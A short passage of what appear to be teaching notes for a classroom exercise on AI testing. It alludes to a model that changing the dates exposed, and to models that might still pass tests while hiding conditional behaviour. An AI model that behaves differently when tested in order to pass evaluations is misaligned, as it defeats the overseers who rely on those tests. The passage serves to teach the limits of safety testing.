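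If students conclude in step 3 that testing is useless, the teacher can point out that changing the dates eliminated Q. If they conclude that the model is now safe, the teacher can ask them to invent a fourth model that would also have passed.
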